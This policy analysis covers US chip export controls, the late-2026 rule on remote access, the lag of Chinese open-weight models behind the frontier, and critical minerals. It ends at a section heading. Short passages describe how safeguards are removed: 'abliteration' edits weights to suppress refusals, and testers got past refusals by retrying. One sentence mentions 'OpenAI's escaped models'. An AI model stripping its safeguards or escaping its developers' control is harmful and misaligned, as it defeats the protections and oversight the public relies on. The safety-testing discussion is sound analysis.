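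The rule on renting came on 16 November, as Trump left for an Asian trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that it could reach the industry as early as September. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was facing growing criticism at the time over his handling of the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it did not write. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access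 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the announcement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give a restricted company "a significant volume of computing power". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 embargoed countries. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so it has not committed to refusing them.

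Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid it either, because the control applies however small the share of American content.

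Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre will not supply them, the government presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The duty extends to intermediaries, so renting to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one counts as serving the Chinese company.

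The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre bought chips for permitted customers and later starts selling large amounts of compute to a restricted one, its owner or operator must get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already selling restricted customers more compute than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

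The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. A company must use the compute exclusively for this purpose and report that use. The exception spares ordinary commerce, but it will be hard to police because the same chips can also train a language model, and an official cannot tell from a report which they are doing.

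The other main change is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licences if they file reports, which Stan says are monthly. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

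The controls also burden friendly countries. The Bureau tightened its checks on factories that make advanced chips for outside designers. Holland & Knight expects this to hurt Israeli designers without prior approval immediately, because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized". Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, or controls on more of their purchases. This threat suggests that Washington does not expect to close the rental route without those governments' help. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

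### Whether the Bureau can regulate a rental

The Bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale, it had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. That support weakens any later claim that the Bureau already had the authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it was still a proposal in November.

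The Bureau now says that the words "for an entity" have always covered chips bought on a restricted company's behalf, and data centres that gave such a company more than half of their compute. Holland & Knight reports that the Bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review calls the claim retroactive and expects it to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. The Bureau's earlier advice had given them good reason to think that renting compute was legal.

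A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, the claim about the past may deter companies even if it is legally weak, since a company whose data centre depends on future shipments from Nvidia has a lot to lose from a dispute with the Bureau. The Bureau issued an "interim final" rule, which can take effect before the public has commented (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Lawyers can still influence the details by submitting comments until 19 January 2027.

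Little had changed by the end of November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the rule was published on 19 November and links to instructions for American companies claiming the exemption, with a warning that the instructions may change. Decisions on existing data centres, due around the February deadline, will provide the first real evidence of how strict the rule is.

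### How large 12,000,000 units is

A data centre's total processing performance (TPP) is the sum of the TPP of its chips. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, prescribe this method for licence applications. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the 12,000,000 threshold (The Vanguard USA gives a rounder figure of 750). The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which lowers the number to about 330 chips.

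The threshold of 760 H100s is far below the size of a frontier cluster. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the threshold, and developers have built larger ones since. No company could train a 2026 frontier model on 760 H100s in a useful amount of time.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which works out at 57 days. The same work would take about 153 days on 760 chips of the same power. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the threshold and still repeat the training of a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024, if it could spend five months on the training and used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

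A customer could also rent 700 chips in each of several unlinked data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for serving customers or running many small experiments. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each restricted customer or to all of a data centre's restricted customers together. The Bureau's explanation refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer, a data centre with ten Chinese customers could supply them with more than 7,000 H100s without a licence. The rule looks well designed to stop one Chinese developer from renting a frontier cluster, but much less able to stop Chinese companies from renting compute in general.

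### How far denial has worked

The controls' clearest success is the gap in total compute between the United States and China. By Kahl's figures, Chinese companies hold only about ten percent of the world's supply. The controls caused only part of this gap, because America also spends much more.

Chinese factories have not made enough AI chips to replace those blocked by the controls. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls and had a reason to choose a low figure, but a year later Rhodium Group's comparison of Chinese manufacturing capacity with TSMC's also suggested a shortfall. The controls on chipmaking machines and fast memory may matter more here than the ban on finished chips, because they limit how quickly Huawei can expand production.

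Smuggling has made up some of the difference. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The true number is very uncertain, but if the middle estimate is about right, it was not far below the number of AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were probably better.

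In the best-known recent case, still unproven, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of deals worth $12 billion between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports criticism of Lutnick for not placing Megaspeed on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. Even if all the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies might have rented them, which most lawyers would have considered legal before November. Inspections and prosecutions can address smuggling, but restricting rentals required a new rule.

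Renting may now be the larger route. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These figures are projections, and rented chips are hard to count when neither the provider nor the customer wants to publicise the arrangement. If they are right, the November rule could cut China's AI compute by at most a quarter at the end of 2026, or a third a year later, even if Chinese companies lost every rented chip and replaced none. The actual loss should be smaller because of the threshold, the exception for recommender systems and any licences the Bureau grants.

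Kahl's figure of ten percent may cover only chips that Chinese companies own. If so, and if they rent a quarter of the compute they use, as estimated, they would still be far behind, with about 13 percent of the world's compute (10 divided by 0.75).

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Singh reports the claim without confirming it. The claim leaves open whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them. If it is true, the ban on Nvidia's best chips raised the cost of using them but did not keep them from the developers who mattered most.

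### Why China has bought so few H200s

After Washington relaxed its control on the H200, Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved only small amounts of the chip for Chinese customers. Nvidia said it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In November Singh still described Nvidia as having lost the Chinese market.

Chinese policy is probably a large part of the reason. Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which it attributed to geopolitics and competition from Chinese chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the discussions when Trump and Xi met in May, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting the controls eased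 as China pushes to make its own chips.

The American conditions on sales are another possible explanation. The volume cap, testing, customer checks and the government's share of the proceeds make an H200 slower and more expensive to obtain. Chinese buyers might also hesitate to build a data centre around the chip because Washington could cut off supply again, as it did in April 2025. Chinese developers may also have had access to a better chip, the B200, which has more than twice the processing power of an H200. Until November, they could apparently rent one in Malaysia without breaking any rule.

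These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different things. If Chinese developers ignored the H200 because they could rent Blackwells, orders should rise after February 2027, when the rental rule starts to limit that access. If American conditions were the obstacle, orders should rise when Washington relaxes them. If Beijing is holding its companies back, neither change will make much difference. In that case, the low sales reflect a Chinese decision to do without American chips, and it would be wrong to count them as a success for the American policy of denying chips to China.

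### Preserving the lead or building a rival industry

In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule, saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The reasoning is that frontier training needs enormous compute and China cannot yet make enough chips, so it must do without any it cannot buy or rent. Introl, which installs data-centre equipment and is not a neutral source, says the data show the gap in compute widening under the controls.

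Chip companies have long objected that export controls also hurt the country that imposes them. SIA (2024), the trade association of the American semiconductor industry, told the Bureau that China had accounted for 35 percent of American chip sales in 2022 and that those sales paid for research. SIA could quote the Bureau itself, which had acknowledged that export controls may reduce research funding. But the 35 percent figure covers all chips, not just AI chips, and the companies now selling AI chips have plenty of customers outside China.

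The more serious objection is that controls create a protected market for Huawei. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips will usually prefer them, because they are better and its engineers already know CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Without access to those chips, it has to help Huawei improve. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, though he had a commercial reason to say so. DeepSeek's plans now give the argument some support. According to Singh, DeepSeek intends to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. Other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on CUDA.

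This evidence is weaker than it looks, because China's government had already spent years and many billions of dollars building a domestic chip industry before October 2022. The controls can be blamed only for speeding up that effort, and nobody has measured by how much. The H200 episode also counts against Huang's remedy, because offering more American chips cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on them if Beijing will not let those companies buy them freely.

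Supporters and critics of the controls can both be right, but about different years. The controls reduce China's compute in any year when they keep out more chips than they cause Chinese factories to add. In 2023 the added production must have been close to zero, since a chip factory takes years to build and equip. By the early 2030s it could be large. Policymakers should accept this tradeoff if they believe the next two or three years will decide the contest, but worry about it if they expect the contest to last decades.

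The most useful evidence would be an annual count of the AI chips that Chinese factories deliver, adjusted for performance, compared with the number that Chinese companies import, smuggle and rent. If domestic production grows faster than foreign supply shrinks, the case for denying China chips weakens each year. DeepSeek's V5 will be a more immediate test. A strong model trained on schedule, mostly on Huawei chips, would show that a leading Chinese developer can manage without Nvidia, but not that the controls caused this. A long delay, or a quiet return to rented Nvidia chips, would suggest that the controls still work. At present, the evidence supports the view that the controls can limit the amount of compute in China for a few years, but gives much less reason to think they can do so indefinitely.

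### Precautions

The Bureau presents the November rule as a kind of safety measure, arguing that advanced models could help hostile governments develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, and that less compute would hold those governments back. The rule restricts who may use the chips without regulating how carefully they use them. Its main conditions concern ownership, location and quantity, and the testing required for the H200 covers only the chip, not the models that run on it.

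Controls could still make it easier for the leading side to take precautions. An American developer with a twelve-month lead can more easily spend three months on testing than one with a four-month lead. But the rules don't require developers to use the time that way, and they don't restrict a developer's American competitors. The May 2026 meeting is some evidence that denying China chips doesn't make cooperation on safety impossible. MLex reports that the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI governance even as their disputes over chips and computing power continued.

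## Chinese open-weight models and the size of the American lead

American export controls have limited how much compute Chinese developers can get, but several have stayed within a year of the American frontier and published their models. As of 4 December 2026, the United States still leads, by four to eight months according to most independent estimates.

### DeepSeek R1 and its cost

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allowed almost any use, and published a paper explaining the training. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, and the model had learned to reason at greater length. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one set of machine-learning tasks, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 came four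 months after o1, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

Press reports put the cost of R1 at less than $6 million. DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covered only the final training run of V3, the general model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek stated in its technical report on V3 that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the purchase of chips, and R1's additional training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. It is a fair estimate of what a competitor would pay to repeat the run if it already knew exactly what to do, but it is little guide to what DeepSeek spent on developing the method.

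The price to customers was harder to dismiss. DeepSeek charged about $2 for a million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, puts R1's cost at a thirtieth of o1's. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that V3 roughly followed the existing trend of falling costs and matched American models seven to ten months older. Even if he was right, American policymakers now had to plan for a Chinese competitor that was less than a year behind and gave its models away.

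### The models of late 2026

DeepSeek followed with V4 Pro in April 2026. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. By late September, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had added GLM-5.3, and the phone maker Xiaomi had added MiMo-V2.6.

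The table gives scores from September 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and is produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The first three Chinese scores come from a comparison by Xiaomi, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The DeepSeek score comes from VentureBeat and is for a smaller model than V4 Pro.

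| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Open | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 39 |

Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code. The best American models built one for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none.

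### Measuring a lead in months

A 12-point gap on an index means little by itself, so researchers convert it into a time lag. They take the follower's best model, find the date when the leader first had a model at least as good, and count the months from then until the follower reached its score.

Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its criterion for catching up is lenient, since an open model counts as level with an older closed one if it wins in at least five percent of repeated resamples of the benchmark results. The lag rises to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher. Epoch AI also found a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,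 which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. The same data can therefore support a lead of four, six or eight and a half months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which measured only hacking, put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The four-to-seven-month range understates DeepSeek's lag, because on that network V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier in hacking.

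CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI committed in advance to a set of tests, some of them not public. On a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent, but on a private one the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although private testers may exaggerate the gap when they use outside hosts that run the open models badly.

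CAISI also estimated how the gap affects a model's chance of solving a task. It models this chance as σ(*θ* − *δ*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

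Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the test. Estimates of how far Zhipu's GLM-5.2 lagged on its release date, 16 June 2026, range from two months or less to nearly seven months. The table draws on AISI, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and yaroslavvb's calculations from the Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

| Tester and test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
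|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

A lag measured on the day the follower releases a model is also the smallest it will be until the follower's next release, because it grows by a month every month in between. On tests that developers could not prepare for, the measured lag is mostly in the upper half of the four-to-eight-month range.

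### Open against closed is not China against America

Epoch AI and AISI compared open models with closed ones. In the first half of 2026 this was nearly the same as comparing China with America, but only because China's best models were open and no other country's open models were as good. Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without publishing the weights. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of gpt-oss and Gemma, but not those of their best models.

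If Moonshot stopped publishing its best work, the gap between open and closed models would widen without China losing any ground. If an American company published a frontier model, the gap would close without any progress in China, although Chinese developers could then download the model. A defence ministry worried about the Chinese army needs to compare American and Chinese models, while a hospital worried about criminals needs to compare open and closed ones, because criminals can use any model they can download.

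### How followers catch up

Published research is the easiest help for a laboratory to get. Any laboratory could read how DeepSeek trained R1. The consultancy BCG (2026) describes Chinese laboratories building directly on each other's weights and designs.

Training a model of a given quality also gets cheaper each year as developers find better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of roughly 3 times a year, with a range of about 2 to 5. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was 4 times a year. A rate of 10 times a year is higher than either figure, but the older estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later improvements such as the reasoning training behind R1.

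If a capability costs $100 million today and efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, its cost after *t* years is $100 million divided by *r*^*t*.

| Years from now | Gain of 3 times a year | Gain of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |

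A follower with $10 million to spend would wait about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. So a government that wants to deny a capability to everyone with a modest budget can expect to succeed for a year or two at most, unless the methods stay secret.

But the Chinese lag is shorter than a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. Better methods alone could explain that difference only if efficiency improved more than a hundredfold a year, far above the published estimates. Either OpenAI used much more compute than it needed to, or Moonshot had other help.

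Distillation may be part of that help. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, saves the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This spares the developer much of the trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes "much of" China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and adds that American firms help supply training data.

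It is hard to tell how much distillation has contributed, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits may be a sign of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises as a possible explanation. A distilled model can learn only what its teacher model demonstrates, and the public versions of the best American models have safeguards against developing exploits. But a shortage of compute, or the developer's lower interest in hacking, could also explain the failure.

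American companies are trying to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures can make copying harder, but a company that sells answers to millions of customers will always sell some to a competitor posing as a customer.

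Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. But Chinese labs do not depend only on such moves. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Tighter visa rules or bans on job changes would not have stopped these researchers.

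### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because users can copy the weights and run the model on private machines.

Users can also remove the safeguards that developers usually train into a model to make it refuse harmful requests. In one method, called "abliteration", the user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it complies, finds the pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI did not test models altered this way, so its results show only how much harmful help a person can get by asking an unaltered model.

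Hardware still limits who can run open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips hold. A laptop can't run it, but a criminal group that can rent a few servers could. The limit is also temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

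AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. That time may be running short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 could do this even though it was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking at the time.

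Beijing could order Moonshot to stop publishing models, but neither Beijing nor Washington could take Kimi K3 away from users who already have it. That weakens the comparison that Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, make in their foreword between Chinese models and telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it cost billions of dollars. Models are easier to replace than hardware, as Rhodium Group found. But a company might still come to depend on the next version, which Beijing could withhold.

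### How widely companies use Chinese models

BCG dates China's lead in downloads of open models to late 2025. Adoption in the United States is also substantial. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data in the House report from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes companies that run models on their own servers, but it also excludes those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. People who use a service for switching between models are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one.

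The House investigators looked at three companies. Anysphere built its own programming model on Kimi K2.5, DoorDash approved several families of Chinese models, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb told Reuters its AI work still "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", so using Chinese models doesn't necessarily mean depending on them.

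Price explains much of the appeal, though the size of the saving depends on the comparison. According to BCG, Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens in May 2026 and GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. Uren cites differences of up to 30 times. AISI found that finishing the same hacking tasks cost $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of this apparent Chinese price advantage, however, comes from using a weaker model. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests but up to 41 percent more expensive on the other two.

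### Tests of the safeguards

The safeguards on Chinese models vary, but none of those tested would stop a determined attacker. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, even when testers used published methods for getting around safeguards, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

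Security teams ask AI models for much of the same help as attackers do, which mattered when Hugging Face had to turn to GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. His argument seems stronger for models that can write new exploits, because defenders can use such models under supervision without anyone publishing the weights. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not cover open models.

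### The debate over restrictions

For more than a year, American officials have considered restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. The release of Kimi K3 revived the discussion, and officials considered issuing public security warnings or limiting government purchases instead of imposing a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Reuters found that the administration had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the issue.

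Members of Congress have proposed going further. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November Garbarino and Moolenaar proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek. The chairmen also want an American alternative, because they found no domestic open model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

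Uren finds the chairmen's case on security "a bit handwavy". They warn that ordinary tests may miss dangers in Chinese models, but he points out that this is true of any AI system. He prefers the proposal for an American alternative. A broader ban would also be hard to enforce. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear a law against downloading their models. Such a law might deter large American companies, but it would do little about copies already in circulation or users abroad. Nvidia opposes restrictions, and it has a commercial interest because American companies need chips to run Chinese models.

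American open-weight models also pose safety risks. The main argument for them is competition with China. If American developers respond to that competition by publishing more capable weights, they give up the safeguards that closed models now have. An American open model would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but, like a Chinese one, it could not be recalled after release.

### Why the lead may matter more than the months suggest

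Every public estimate of the lead leaves out models that companies have not released or that outsiders have not tested. This matters more as companies hold back their strongest systems. Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos in April 2026 so that the government and selected companies could prepare for its hacking abilities. Anthropic released a safeguarded version in June, but days later the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which forced it to suspend the model for everyone. As a rough indication of the difference, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on CAISI's private programming test, while GLM-5.2, released more than two months later, scored 42 percent.

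When a developer withholds a model, competitors also cannot distil its answers, and they learn less about which methods worked. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. The best open model in October was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, so the gap had not obviously begun to widen, but half a year is too short to tell.

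Compute could widen the American lead further. BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China. This gap matters more as customers move from chatbots to agents, which work on long tasks and use far more tokens, and as developers use AI to do research. With eight times the compute, a country can run eight times as many copies of an equally good model. In July, Moonshot said demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to their limit.

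Open weights partly get around that shortage, because an American or Brazilian company that downloads Kimi K3 runs it on its own chips or on rented ones. China's shortage of compute therefore limits the spread of its models less than it limits the experiments needed to produce new ones. A wider lead in research might eventually allow the United States to pull away, but the models that Chinese developers have already published would still be in circulation.

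## Rare earths, Taiwan and the Gulf: what the United States needs from others

Chinese developers are short of compute, but the United States depends on other countries for much of its own. Its best chips come from Taiwan, the machines that print them come from the Netherlands, many of the raw materials pass through Chinese refineries, and the Gulf states offer money and electricity for new data centres. As of 4 December 2026, no supplier had cut the United States off from AI. China had come closest to using its position to coerce the United States, and its mineral controls had already won it concessions on chips.

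### What the minerals are used for

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but hard to separate from one another because their chemistry is similar. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calls separation the technical core of processing. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of rare-earth consumption by value. These magnets turn the motors of electric cars, wind turbines and factory machines, and data centres and weapons need them too.

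The other three minerals, gallium, germanium and antimony, have small markets. Gallium goes into lasers and into specialised chips for defence, telecoms and high-performance computers (Schnebele, *Gallium*, 2026). Germanium goes into fibre-optic cable, infrared lenses and solar cells for satellites (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026). Antimony goes mainly into flame retardants, lead alloys and ammunition (US Geological Survey, *Antimony*, 2026).

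China's share usually grows between the mine and the finished product. The table uses the IEA's figures for rare earths and the Geological Survey's for gallium and antimony. The Survey gives no share for germanium, so that figure comes from *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by India's Takshashila Institution.

| Material | China's share of world output | Chinese controls on 4 December 2026 |
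|---|---|---|
| Rare earths used in magnets | 60% mined, 91% refined, 94% of magnets (2024) | Licences needed for dysprosium, terbium and magnets containing them |
| Gallium | 99% of primary metal (2025) | Licences needed; ban on sales to the US suspended |
| Germanium | About 60% | Licences needed; ban on sales to the US suspended |
| Antimony | 36% mined (2025) | Licences needed; ban on sales to the US suspended |

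AI processors are mostly silicon, so a mineral embargo would hurt American carmakers and weapons makers long before it stopped Nvidia. The IEA estimates that the broadest Chinese controls on rare earths, if fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* uses a Geological Survey model to estimate that a complete cut-off of both minerals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the first measures production at risk and the second measures lost income. Neither measures military need, and Schnebele notes that many defence systems have no effective substitute for gallium chips.

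### The controls and the truce

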